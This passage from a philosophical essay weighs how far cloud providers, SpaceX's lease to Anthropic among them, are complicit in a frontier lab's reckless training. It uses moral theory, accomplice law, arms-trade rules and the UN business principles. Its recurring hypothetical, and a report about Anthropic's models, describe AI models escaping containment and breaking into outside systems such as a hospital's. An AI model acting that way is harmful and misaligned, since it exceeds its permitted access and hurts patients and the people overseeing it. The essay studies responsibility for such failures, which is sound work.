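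A provider shouldn't get a higher number for shared purpose just because the purpose is more terrible. The number depends on overlap, strength and guidance, which don't measure how terrible a purpose is, so a provider could completely share a wrongful purpose that is trivial.

A better version would multiply everything by badness:

**blame = responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose)**

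If shared purpose runs from 0 to 1, the provider in the last example has a shared purpose of 0.3. It scores 0.6 for the minor wrong and 5.4 for the serious one, so the blame rises in proportion to the badness. Changing the scale for badness would also no longer change which of two providers scores higher, because it would multiply both scores by the same amount. Someone would still have to decide how much shared purpose should count compared with contribution.

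The original formula has a different fault when the contribution is zero. Suppose a cloud company supplies the lab with nothing and has no influence on it, but its chief executive hopes the lab's managers will ignore their engineers. With a responsibility of 1 and a shared purpose of 5, the company gets a score of 5, more than twice the lessor's. Yet Lepora and Goodin hold that agents who contribute nothing aren't complicit.

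The reading notes avoid this result by adding a threshold, so that an agent that contributes nothing is not complicit, whatever its other scores. The definition of responsibility may already have this effect. It covers responsibility *for contributing*, and a company that isn't contributing can't know that it is. Its responsibility would then be zero, and so would its score.

Even with a threshold, the score rises suddenly. If the same company rented the lab a few machines and contributed 0.01, its score would jump from 0 to 5.08. The formula would then rate a tiny supplier that shared the lab's purpose as more blameworthy than a fully responsible lessor with a contribution of 0.5 and no shared purpose, which would score 4. The revised formula has the same fault. This may matter little for hyperscalers, which usually contribute a lot and seldom want a lab to be reckless, but it is a reason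 not to use the formula to rank small suppliers against large ones.

The formula omits some relevant facts, such as special duties. Lepora and Goodin discuss a crowded beach where nobody rescues a drowning swimmer. All the competent swimmers may be to blame, but the lifeguard is more to blame because lifeguards have a special duty to rescue people. Similarly, a cloud provider that had promised to watch a lab's cluster for escaping models would be more to blame for ignoring one than a provider that had made no promise. Someone could account for the promise by raising the first provider's score for contribution or responsibility, but neither input is really about special duties.

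Blame may also be the wrong thing to calculate when making a decision. The book's abstract presents the formula as a heuristic for decisions, but the formula measures *pro tanto* blame. As a published review of Mellema's book points out, people facing a terrible choice want to know whether contributing to a wrong would be *justified*. Whether others could blame them for it is a later question. A hyperscaler can't use a score of 5.04 alone to decide whether to switch off a cluster, because it also has to consider what would happen if it did.

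The same reviewer still recommends Lepora and Goodin's book over Mellema's to readers who aren't philosophers. Other commentators are also broadly favourable. Calain (2017), in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, calls the book dense and "utterly precise", and says some readers may at first be disconcerted to see humanitarian work used to illustrate complicity. Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, is persuaded that it can sometimes be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose.

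In a 2016 reply to their critics Peter French and Steven Ratner, Lepora and Goodin acknowledge some disagreements but mainly want to use the criticism to develop their proposals.

Lepora and Goodin argue in their book that a doctor should respect a torture victim's wish for treatment, even if treating the victim makes the doctor complicit in the torture. Shue points out that some torture aims to reduce its victims to an infantile state, so they may no longer be able to make such decisions. In their reply to Shue and others, Lepora and Goodin accept this but argue that a doctor who refused treatment for that reason would abandon the victim. The refusal could also reinforce the torturers' message that the victim is helpless, which would make the doctor complicit in the torture.

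An agent can therefore contribute to a wrong by withdrawing, so a fair assessment has to score withdrawal too. If the hyperscaler switched off the cluster while the lab's safety staff were still tracing the escaped model, it would stop contributing to the training but might make it harder for the staff to find the model before it reached another hospital.

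## Does it matter that the provider does not direct the use?

The hyperscaler in the hospital case never told the lab what to train or how to train it. Many suppliers would think this clears the hyperscaler of complicity, because a supplier sells something useful and the customer is responsible for how they use it. We can call a company that holds this view a *neutral supplier*.

There are good reasons to think it matters that the provider does not direct the use. The lab's managers are competent adults who read a warning and ignored it, and nobody at the provider urged them to. The chips are also not harmful in themselves, since they could have been used to forecast the weather or screen new drugs.

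Commerce also depends on people sticking to their own jobs. A paper mill doesn't read the books printed on its paper. The lab understands its model and the hyperscaler understands cooling, and each works best if it can leave the other's business alone. If the hyperscaler had to investigate the lab, perhaps the electricity company would have to investigate the hyperscaler, and so on through the economy.

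A large cloud provider that judged its customers would also be deciding who may build AI. It is unelected, doesn't have to give reasons or hear appeals, and may compete with the customer it is judging. A neutral supplier can argue that no company should have this power and that declining to use it is right.

### The lab's free choice

The point about the managers is familiar from the law of causation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) sets out and criticises its best-known form, which comes from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. On their account, the law normally relieves a person of responsibility when someone else makes a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention to exploit a situation that person created, provided the two aren't acting in concert.

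In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) describes a bomber who lights a fuse outside someone's house. The wind blows the fuse out, and a passing arsonist relights it. The bomber isn't guilty of murder, although nobody would have died if he hadn't left the bomb there. A neutral supplier would compare the lab's managers to the arsonist.

But even defenders of this doctrine don't think it clears accomplices. Glanville Williams, who built on Hart and Honoré's work, held that only "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter" is responsible, "along with his accomplices". He and Kadish think the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity because accomplices don't cause what principals freely do. So the managers' choice shows at most that the hyperscaler didn't cause the break-in. The hyperscaler may still be complicit in the recklessness that led to it.

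Courts also apply the doctrine unevenly, and one person's responsibility doesn't always cancel another's. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer firing at him kills the hostage, the officer may be liable for negligence, but courts still hold the gunman responsible. Likewise, a doctor who treats a stabbing victim carelessly may share the blame for the death with the attacker. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that courts have to weigh several factors in such cases, including whether the later act was foreseeable.

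The doctrine protects a supplier only if the customer's choice is informed. If the lab's managers had never seen their engineers' report, they would have been careless rather than informed, and the doctrine wouldn't protect the hyperscaler. Strangely, the hyperscaler would then be safer supplying a lab that knowingly endangers people than one that does so by mistake.

The doctrine also fits a continuing lease badly. The bomber had finished his part before the arsonist arrived, but the hyperscaler kept the cluster running for a week after the managers refused to pause. Their refusal came after the lease but before the hyperscaler supplied that week's electricity, so it did not intervene between that supply and the break-in. A neutral supplier could rightly reply that the managers chose again every day to carry on, but a hyperscaler that knew what they were doing would also have chosen every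 day to keep supplying them.

Kaiserman thinks it is wrong to convict people of crimes that others committed, and he would abolish accomplice liability in criminal law. But he would hold helpers partially responsible for the harm, depending on how much they contributed. His main example is a gun trader who sells a gun to a man she knows is planning a murder, though she doesn't particularly want the victim to die. (The dealer in Kutz's bank robbery was only careless.) Kaiserman denies that she murdered anyone, but he thinks she has to answer for her contribution. Similarly, a hyperscaler may have to answer for helping a developer train a model recklessly, even though it didn't train the model itself.

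### General-purpose machines

Kaiserman also mentions an Alabama court that treated someone as guilty of making illegal liquor because they brought the distiller lunch so that he could keep working. This seems absurd, which suggests that the neutral supplier is right about some goods. The distiller would have needed lunch on any other day too, and could presumably have got it from someone else.

A general-purpose product usually protects its seller because the seller doesn't know what the buyer will do with it. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives can assume that his customers cook. If a man says he is going to stab his brother, the shopkeeper can't justify selling him a knife on the grounds that other people use knives for cooking.

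Renting a cluster to a frontier lab falls somewhere between selling a wrongdoer lunch and selling them a knife. The provider can fairly defend itself by saying that chips have many good uses, such as weather forecasting, until it has some reason to suspect that the lab is reckless. Once it knows that the lab is using its chips to train without containment, that defence carries little weight.

### The division of responsibility

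Dividing responsibility works well when everyone does their part. A pharmacist relies on a doctor to choose the right drug, and patients would wait much longer if she repeated every diagnosis. But if she notices that a prescription is for ten times the normal dose, she should call the doctor before filling it. The doctor still decides what to prescribe, but the pharmacist can no longer assume the doctor has done it properly.

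*National Coal Board v Gamble*, an English case that Kaiserman cites, shows how small a part can make a supplier an accomplice. A driver loaded his lorry with coal at a colliery, and the Coal Board's weighbridge operator told him it was over the legal weight. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The High Court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the offence of driving an overloaded lorry. One judge compared the Board to the seller of a gun, who "may be indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and still be an accomplice.

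The Board didn't direct the driver, and coal is a highly general-purpose product. But the Board's operator knew about the offence and could have kept the coal until the driver unloaded some of it. He was not required to follow lorries or inspect their brakes. The case therefore supports a limited duty, compatible with commerce, to act on what one learns in the ordinary course of supplying.

The fact that a provider does not direct the use doesn't settle how much it should investigate. The division of responsibility is still a good reason for the provider not to run the lab's safety tests itself, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore a report that the lab has stopped running them, especially if no regulator can step in.

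### Who should judge the customers?

The worry about arbitrary power is harder to answer. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks one person dominates another if they have the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never use it. A provider dominates a lab in this sense if its chief executive can take away the lab's machines whenever they disapprove of it. The lab may soften its criticism of the provider, or drop a product that competes with the provider's, even if no one has threatened it.

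A provider that calls itself neutral can still refuse to renew a lease or keep its newest chips for its own models, and it needn't explain either decision. A lab is better protected if it and the provider agree in advance on the grounds for suspending service. For example, a lease could allow suspension if the lab's own safety staff report that containment has failed and the lab carries on. An evaluator whom both companies trust could decide whether this has happened, and the lab could get its machines back once it fixed the problem.

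Such a clause could still be abused. If the few companies with enough chips all adopted the same standard, a lab unfairly judged to have failed it would have no other supplier. This is a reason to keep the grounds for refusal narrow. A provider has a much better case for refusing to run an uncontained model than for refusing a lab whose politics it dislikes.

The defence that a cloud provider is only a neutral supplier would be much stronger if the law forbade providers to choose their customers. A telephone company can leave misuse to the police because it has to serve everyone who pays. Governments could treat cloud companies the same way and have a regulator judge the labs. Until they do, cloud companies are free to refuse customers, and that freedom counts against the defence.

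### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have long argued about people who help with a wrong without wanting it. Alphonsus Liguori, in his eighteenth-century *Theologia Moralis*, distinguished two kinds of cooperation. Someone who shares the wrongdoer's bad intention cooperates *formally*, which is always a sin. Someone who helps with the bad action without intending the wrong cooperates *materially*, which is sometimes permissible.

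Material cooperation needs a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger when the wrong is more serious, when the help is close to the wrong (*proximate*) rather than distant from it (*remote*), and when the wrongdoer could not manage without the help (*necessary*).

In 1679, for example, Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no mortal sin by knowingly helping his master climb through a window to rape a woman, if he does it for fear of something like dismissal. The servant might not want the rape, but his help is close to a terrible wrong, and keeping his job isn't a good enough reason to give it.

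Under this tradition, therefore, a hyperscaler that doesn't share the lab's bad will may be permitted to help, but it still needs a reason. When it signs the lease, its help is remote, and the ordinary benefits of trade are probably reason enough. When it keeps the cluster running after learning that the managers have refused to pause, its help is proximate, and nobody can replace it within the week. Rent is then a poor reason to continue, but giving the safety staff two days to trace an escaped model may be a good one.

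This reasoning doesn't apply perfectly to compute. The master wants to commit the rape, so it is clear what sharing his bad will would mean. The lab's managers want speed and only tolerate the danger. A theologian could extend the idea of formal cooperation to recklessness, which seems natural, and say that a provider cooperates formally if it accepts the danger along with the managers, as the provider that refused to move the launch date did.

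The servant is also under his master's power. A hyperscaler may be larger and richer than the lab it supplies, so the excuses theologians framed for frightened servants seldom fit it. Holding a ladder takes a few moments, whereas a lease lasts for years. A provider can move from remote to proximate help just by keeping the machines running, while the servant has to do something new.

### Arms sales

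Arms sellers also say that they don't decide what happens to their products. Yet some of the best arguments for selling arms don't depend on the seller being neutral. James Christensen, a political theorist, examines one in *Arming the Outlaws*. An oppressive government may still face an unjust invasion, and its citizens may be better off if it can resist. Weapons can therefore serve a legitimate interest even when the buyer is oppressive. To rely on this argument, a seller has to look closely at the buyer, its enemies and how it is likely to use the weapons.

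A reckless lab can have legitimate needs. Hospitals may rely on its older models, and its safety researchers need chips. A provider might want to keep supplying these users while cutting off the reckless training run. This is difficult if the lab moves its work freely between chips, as Anthropic does, because chips meant for customers can free others for training. Arms sellers have the same problem when a government says that the rifles it is buying are only for its border guards.

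The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 also rejects neutrality, though it binds states, not companies. A state may not authorise a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain other atrocities. In other cases, it must assess the risk of serious abuses and consider ways to reduce it. The treaty encourages the state to reassess its decision if it later learns new information.

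Compute differs from weapons in ways that mostly favour cloud providers. Weapons are made to injure or threaten people, so a seller needs a justification from the start. A provider that rents out compute at arm's length needs one only once it has reason for concern, unless frontier development is wrong in itself. However, an arms exporter can usually say that its government reviewed and approved the sale, while a provider that rents machines to a lab in its own country generally has no such licence. The provider also keeps its machines, whereas a missile exporter hands over its product.

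### Tailoring, continuing supply and control

These comparisons suggest three questions to ask about any supplier. Did it adapt the product to the customer's plan? Does it supply the product once or continuously? Can it later stop the customer from using the product? The last question concerns *retained control*, a supplier's power to limit, condition or end the supply after it has begun.

| What the supplier provides | Adapted to the customer? | One sale or continuing? | Control afterwards |
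|---|---|---|---|
| A kitchen knife | No | One sale | None |
| Chips that the lab buys outright | Usually not | One sale | Little or none |
| Fighter jets with years of maintenance | Often | Continuing | Some |
| A rented cluster of standard chips | A little | Continuing | A lot |
| A rented cluster that the provider designed with the lab | Yes | Continuing | A lot |

Tailoring a product to a customer matters mainly as evidence of what the supplier knew and meant to help with. But designing chips for a lab's models doesn't show that the supplier meant to help the lab act recklessly.

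Continuing supply matters because a cloud provider that learns of a containment failure can change the service it gives the lab that same day, whereas a company that has already sold the lab its chips can only decide whether to sell more.

Control and continuing supply usually go together, but not always. A chip with a remote off switch would give a seller control after a single sale. A provider can also supply a lab for years under a contract that rarely lets it withdraw, as Google and Amazon do with Anthropic. It could then switch off the machines only by breaching that contract.

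Of the three, retained control most weakens the neutral supplier's defence. A supplier that does not direct a customer's work may still be able to stop it. If the supplier knew about a wrong and could easily have ended it, the fact that someone else was in charge is not an adequate defence.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that Anthropic was "evil" and "misanthropic" and hated Western civilisation (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). On 6 May the two companies announced that SpaceX would lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

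*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes posts in which Musk explained his change of mind. He said he had spent a lot of time with senior people at Anthropic the week before to understand how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that he "was impressed". He wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps", and that it reserved the "right to reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

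It isn't clear that SpaceX has any such contractual right. Euronews (2026) and Roytburg point out that the condition wasn't in the press release and that nobody has confirmed whether it is in the contract. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) says only that the contract "allegedly" contains a "Humanity Clause".

The companies' filings give a different picture of the lease, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, shows by comparing them.

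| Date in 2026 | Source | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May or shortly before | Musk's posts | SpaceX can take the machines back if the AI harms humanity |
| 28 May | Musk's posts | A 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side |
| 12 June | SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029; after three months, either company can leave on 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic's registration statement | Up to $120.5 billion, with terms extending into 2029; neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, and then 90 days' notice applies |

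Musk's description of a 180-day lease is closer to the prospectus than it looks, because the shortest time the lease could last, though not its full term, was three months plus 90 days' notice, or about 180 days. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes don't include anything like his claim about harm to humanity. But a summary can leave out a clause, and SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it didn't need to file the agreements themselves.

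The filed exit terms will let SpaceX leave for any reason from early 2027, whether because Claude has done something terrible, because SpaceX wants the chips for its own Grok models, or because another customer has offered more. SpaceX's stated reason for wanting this exit is commercial. Musk wrote that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC that the company had negotiated for flexibility and that, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

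That last remark supports the neutral supplier's case by confirming that the machines are general-purpose. But it also means that SpaceX could stop supplying a reckless lab without being left with a useless data centre, so it would find it hard to argue that stopping would cost too much. That argument has since become a little more plausible. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

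The exit terms in the filing are slow as a safety measure. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, the agreements would end between early April and late June 2027, depending on when in January and March the fixed periods finish. Even after the fixed periods, 90 days' notice is a long time, given that the model in the hospital case broke into the hospital a week after the managers refused to pause.

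The right that Musk described might be faster, but it applies only when an AI *harms* humanity, so a lab could train without containment for months and not trigger it as long as nobody got hurt. It is also unclear what counts as harming humanity. Wiping one hospital's schedule is a serious wrong to its patients, but people might reasonably disagree about whether it meets that standard. Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide, and calls this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

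So far, SpaceX doesn't seem to have used either power. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither company was known to have given notice. The deal's maximum value had risen from $84.5 billion in the confidential draft Reuters described in September to $120.5 billion in October. Both figures came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. SpaceX may have thought those incidents weren't serious enough to act on, or that Anthropic had dealt with them properly, but it has published nothing that shows which.

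### Does a right to take back the machines reduce responsibility?

Suppose a provider has a contractual right to suspend a lab's cluster within a day if the lab ignores a containment failure. Signing a lease that lets it stop a run counts in the provider's favour, and the right may also make the lab's managers more careful if they know about it. But if the provider later learns of a containment failure and does nothing, it can't claim, as a provider without that right could, that its contract prevented it from stopping the run.

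Providers shouldn't take this as a reason to avoid later blame by signing away their control, because giving up control is also a choice. If a provider agrees to supply a frontier lab for ten years without a right to exit over safety failures, although it could have negotiated one, it has knowingly made itself unable to respond to a foreseeable danger. It is then more to blame for agreeing to those terms, even if it may be less to blame for not switching off the machines later.

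A company's commercial reasons for wanting the right to end a lease shouldn't matter much. If SpaceX can end a lease to make room for Grok, it can also end it because the customer is endangering people. The company should be judged by what it could have done with that power when it learned of the danger.

A right that exists only in a post on X gives the provider no more control than it already had, so the provider earns no credit for keeping the lease open to correction. The post may even do some harm, because officials or members of the public who believe that SpaceX will cut off a dangerous model may press less hard for other safeguards. If the right Musk claimed turned out not to exist, SpaceX would have misled them, which would be a separate wrong, not complicity in one of Anthropic's.

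Musk's posts may also affect what SpaceX can claim not to have known. A supplier that says it has examined a customer's safety practices can expect to be judged on that examination. If a competent check would have found a serious fault, SpaceX can't easily say that safety was never its responsibility. But it would be unfair to assume that Musk learned everything from a week of conversations with senior staff that an auditor would have found.

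Musk's earlier condemnation of Anthropic is weaker evidence of complicity than critics might think. He says he changed his mind before he agreed to the lease, so he may not have supplied a company he believed to be evil. Calling a lab misanthropic also isn't the same as knowing that its containment is broken. If he had still thought Anthropic evil in May, his willingness to supply it would reflect badly on him, even if there was no wrong for SpaceX to be complicit in.

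A provider can also use its power without ending the supply. In July an X user suggested that Musk could cripple Anthropic by withdrawing its computing power. Musk replied that he wouldn't use the relationship to harm a competitor, adding "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. This gives Anthropic some reassurance, but on Pettit's view a promise that the powerful party can take back doesn't end domination.

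A provider can also start to direct the use by threatening to withdraw. If it tells a lab that it will suspend the cluster until the lab repairs its containment, it has set a condition on its own help and left the lab to decide everything else. But if it threatens to take the machines away unless the lab releases a model by June, it has begun to direct the use and can no longer say that the lab chose to rush.

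## Do suppliers of indispensable means bear a distinctive responsibility?

If a hyperscaler knowingly keeps a reckless lab's cluster running, we might say it bears a share of the responsibility. The word "share" suggests a fixed amount that the hyperscaler and the lab divide between them, so that the more we blame one, the less we can blame the other. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this assumption the *pie fallacy*, developing a point Michael Zimmerman made in 1985.

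Suppose two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman seems fully responsible for the death, rather than half responsible, because each did exactly what a lone killer would have done. Kaiserman thinks a person's responsibility depends on how much their action contributed to the outcome, how free they were, and what they could foresee. Adding a second guilty person doesn't in itself change any of these.

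Lepora and Goodin treat co-principals similarly, comparing them to business partners, each of whom is liable for all the firm's debts. Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces the passage in *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (1)*.

The managers in the hospital case freely ignored a warning they had read, regardless of what the hyperscaler knew. Blaming the hyperscaler therefore doesn't excuse the managers, and the hyperscaler can't clear itself by showing that they were fully to blame.

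Kaiserman makes an exception if the victim was so hardy that it took both bullets to kill him. He thinks each gunman is then somewhat less responsible, because neither shot was enough on its own. Zimmerman disagrees. The dispute matters for compute because a lab's decision to train a model isn't enough to get it trained. Kaiserman would usually treat a working cluster as part of the background, because it is a normal feature of the situation. But if the hyperscaler knows about the danger, its supply is no longer normal and proper, and might count as a second cause. The lab's managers would then be less responsible than if their supplier had been innocent, even though they did the same thing with the same knowledge. That seems wrong, so Zimmerman's view fits this case better.

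Compensation can be divided, because the patients' losses come to a particular sum. In 2017 OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, advised the NGO BankTrack on how the Guiding Principles on business and human rights apply to banks. It said that a bank that has contributed to a client's abuses should provide a remedy in line with its share of responsibility for the harm, but that no general rule can fix the shares. It also warned that if the one willing company pays for everything, the others have a reason to deny responsibility. The hyperscaler and the lab could therefore split the hospital's bill, even though neither one's blame reduces the other's.

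Someone can also be responsible for what happens next without being to blame for what has already happened. A doctor who takes over a patient after a colleague's mistake isn't to blame for the mistake, but she is responsible for treating its effects. Similarly, when a hyperscaler that signed its lease in good faith first reads the engineers' report, it isn't to blame for the lab's recklessness, but from then on it is responsible for deciding what to do with its machines.

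### Three views of the supplier's responsibility

Philosophers could take at least three views of a company that supplies something a wrongdoer can't do without. On the *ordinary-accomplice view*, we should judge it like anyone else who helps with a wrong. On the *essential-contribution view*, it deserves more blame than other helpers because the wrong depended on its help. On the *control view*, it has an additional kind of responsibility for what happens next because it can stop the wrong or set conditions on its help.

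The ordinary-accomplice view has the advantage of simplicity. It applies the same conditions to a hyperscaler that rents a cluster to a reckless lab as to a friend who lends a burglar a van. To be complicit, each must have contributed with enough knowledge and freedom, and any special status of compute adds no further condition for the hyperscaler.

Criminal law takes a crude version of the ordinary-accomplice view. Kaiserman cites an American case that treated someone as guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while the thief took cash from a register. In an English survey he also cites, nearly 80% of respondents thought murder charges were inappropriate for people who help or encourage others to kill. But someone who holds the ordinary-accomplice view can agree with Lepora and Goodin that complicity has degrees, and blame the hyperscaler more than the person who held the baby.

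The view is less helpful to a hyperscaler that has done nothing wrong so far and has just read the engineers' report. It implies that the hyperscaler will become an accomplice if it carries on as before. But it doesn't distinguish between a supplier whose withdrawal would end the recklessness and one whose withdrawal would only send the lab to a competitor. Nor does it explain why the hyperscaler should try to get the containment repaired when it could avoid complicity by leaving.

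The essential-contribution view does distinguish between these suppliers. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a measure of responsibility that fits it. They count the smallest number of changes, *N*, needed to make the outcome depend on a person's act, and set that person's degree of responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1). A lab's only supplier scores 1, because the run already depends on it. In the four-supplier example, one other supplier would have to drop out before the run depended on Alder, so Alder scores 1/2.

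Kaiserman thinks this repeats the pie fallacy, since Alder's responsibility falls merely because other suppliers are involved. The measure would also give the electricity company a score of 1 if it were the lab's only source of electricity, the same score as the managers who decided to train without containment. Being essential therefore can't explain why the managers are so much more to blame.

The essential-contribution view still gets something right. A hyperscaler that knows the lab can't find other machines also knows that it could prevent the danger by refusing to supply them. Continuing to supply the lab then seems worse than it would if refusing made no difference. But it seems worse because the hyperscaler knowingly passes up a chance to protect people, and the control view explains that more directly.

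### Electricity companies, chip makers and cloud providers

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, group chip manufacturers, data centres and cloud services as infrastructure providers and call them "indispensable to downstream stakeholders". An electricity company is just as hard to do without. If the responsibilities of these companies towards a reckless lab differ from one another, something other than being indispensable must explain the difference.

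| Supplier | Can the lab replace it quickly? | What does it usually know? | What can it do once training has begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | Seldom, for a particular building | How much power the building uses | Cut off the building |
| Chip maker that sells its chips | Seldom, for the newest chips | What the lab or its cloud provider bought | Refuse the next order |
| Cloud provider | Seldom, for a large cluster | The size and rough type of the work, plus anything its staff hear | Suspend one customer's machines |

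Scarcity alone doesn't explain the difference. A lab might move its work to another cloud within a few months, while a data centre can't move to another electricity grid. The local electricity company may therefore be the hardest of the three to replace, but few people would blame it the most.

Now suppose someone sends the engineers' report to the electricity company by mistake, and its chief executive reads it. The company now knows what it is helping with, so if it does nothing it is complicit by Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard. Blame therefore depends in large part on what a supplier knows. But the company may have a legal duty to supply the building, and cutting the power would also shut down every other customer there. It should probably keep the power on and warn the cloud provider or a public authority.

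A chip maker that has already sold the lab its chips can only refuse the next order, but the lab will take a threat to do so seriously if nobody else makes chips as good. Scarcity matters here because it gives the supplier this leverage.

The cloud provider has the most precise control, because it can suspend only the cluster that the reckless run is using. Of the three factors, knowledge makes the provider answerable for continuing to supply the run, retained control lets it act in time, and scarcity affects how much its action will achieve.

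Anyone who can stop a serious wrong has some duty to do so, even a passer-by with a phone. But the passer-by would have to interfere in someone else's business, while a cloud provider only has to stop giving its own help, and most of us think it is worse to help with a wrong than to fail to prevent one. A friend who takes back the van she lent a burglar stops helping him, but he may steal another van. A police officer can stop the burglary but wasn't helping with it. A provider that supplies a lab's only cluster can end its own help and stop the wrong with one decision, which gives it a stronger duty than either the friend or the officer has.

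This supports a narrower version of the control view than the phrase "suppliers of indispensable means" suggests. A supplier has this extra responsibility when it is still helping and can still change what happens, which many suppliers of indispensable means can't do.

Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, also bases responsibility on power. She argues that multinational corporations are responsible for injustices in the mining and labour that AI depends on because they can influence or disrupt the system that produces those injustices. She finds this power concentrated downstream in the supply chain, among the companies that use what others mine or make. A cloud provider, however, is upstream of the lab. The lab may also have power over the provider, especially if it is the provider's largest customer, so an accuser should show that the provider could have changed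 the lab's behaviour.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles, a company can cause harm to people's rights, contribute to it, or be *directly linked* to it because a business partner causes it in connection with the company's products or services. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes should end its contribution, help remedy the harm, and use its *leverage* to reduce any harm that remains. One that is only linked should also use its leverage, but doesn't have to provide a remedy itself.

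Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. The Guiding Principles also cover potential harm, so a company should act on a dangerous training run before the run hurts anyone.

OHCHR's advice on banks is useful for cloud providers because money is even more general-purpose than compute. In one of its examples, a bank finances a construction project that clearly risks forcing people from their homes. If the bank knew or should have known this, and did nothing to make its client reduce the risk, it may have contributed to the evictions. In another, a bank is one of several financing a client that breaks safety rules it had agreed to follow. The bank is only linked to the resulting harm to workers, but once it finds out, it should use whatever leverage it has.

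A company can also move from one category to another without supplying anything new. OHCHR says that a bank that learns of a continuing abuse and goes too long without taking reasonable steps could eventually be contributing to it. A hyperscaler that asked sensible questions before leasing out a cluster might only be linked to the lab's recklessness. If it then heard that the lab's containment wasn't working and did nothing for months, it would be contributing, even though it was still renting out the same machines at the same price.

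OHCHR and Lepora and Goodin would classify a provider that responds well differently. Suppose the hyperscaler learns of the faulty containment and presses the lab to repair it, but keeps the cluster running for the few days the lab spends on the repair, so training continues. OHCHR would in principle call this linkage, because the provider has taken reasonable steps. Lepora and Goodin would call it complicity, because the provider still knowingly helps, and would then ask whether it did the right thing. Their description seems more accurate, since the machines contribute to the training even if the provider has good intentions, but OHCHR's is more useful for deciding whether the provider owes the patients anything.

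OHCHR adds that a bank can be involved in harm even if it has no leverage over its client. This suggests a small correction to the control view. The provider's connection with the lab gives it a reason to respond, and its leverage determines how it can respond.

A company can also increase its leverage. OHCHR suggests that a bank could take the problem to its client's board, persuade other banks to join in, or make further finance depend on a solution. A cloud provider could likewise make access to its next block of chips depend on a solution. It would have to be more careful about joining with other providers, because competition authorities might suspect a boycott.

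If none of this works, the company should consider ending the relationship. Ruggie (2016), who led the work on the Guiding Principles, writes that this must be an option, particularly when the abuses are severe and nothing improves in a reasonable time. According to the United Nations commentary, leaving is harder when the relationship is "crucial" to the company, for example because the partner provides an essential product or service for which there is no reasonable alternative. A lab that depends on its cloud provider's chips fits this example better than a provider that depends on the lab's payments, so the provider can't easily use the example to excuse staying.

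### Conditions, evidence and suspension

If the control view is right, a provider's responsibility begins before it signs a lease. Under the United Nations commentary, companies should investigate as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risks. OHCHR points out that the law may prevent a bank from leaving a client over its human rights record, and says that contracts should ideally include a right to leave on those grounds. If a cloud provider checks whether its lease allows suspension only after a model has escaped, it may be too late to add that right.

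A sensible lease would require the lab to tell the provider promptly about any serious containment failure, and would specify who at each company must be notified. Otherwise the provider might have a right to suspend the cluster but never learn that it should. The lease would also specify what counts as a repair, so that the provider could not keep inventing reasons to leave the machines off.

The provider would also need evidence that the lab's safeguards work. A signed promise is weak evidence, because a lab that intends to neglect its safeguards will sign one too. It would be better for an outside evaluator to check the lab's isolation and monitoring before each major training run. Because a lab's methods change, the evaluator would have to check again when the lab began a different kind of training.

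A provider with millions of customers can't do this for all of them. OHCHR recommends that banks screen every type of activity lightly and examine the riskiest clients in detail. For a hyperscaler, the riskiest clients might be only a few frontier labs, so it could skip the detailed examination for the weather service.

The provider's response to a problem should depend on how dangerous and urgent the problem is. If a lab is a week late with an evaluator's report, the provider might hold back new capacity. If a model is already reaching outside computers and the managers refuse to stop, as in the hospital case, the provider should suspend the run that day. It should end the lease only if the lab refuses to fix the problem or keeps repeating it, because the provider loses its leverage once the lab leaves. Withdrawing first would more clearly separate the provider from the lab's conduct, but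 it might be less useful.

A provider may also need to act after the harm. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish *recourse*, which halts a harm, from *repair*, which corrects it, *reparation*, which compensates for it, and *prevention*, which addresses it in advance. In the hospital case, suspending the cluster would be recourse and helping the hospital restore its schedule would be repair. Any provider can offer these, and refusing simple help would be callous. But under the Guiding Principles, a provider owes the patients reparation only if it caused or contributed to the harm.

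### Supplying the more careful lab

A provider may have a good reason to supply a lab it disapproves of. Lepora, a doctor, was teaching in a war-torn country when a young soldier asked her whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes. In Soyo_Kim's retelling, she wondered whether this made her complicit, but also thought that a woman he raped would be better off without an infection or an unwanted pregnancy.

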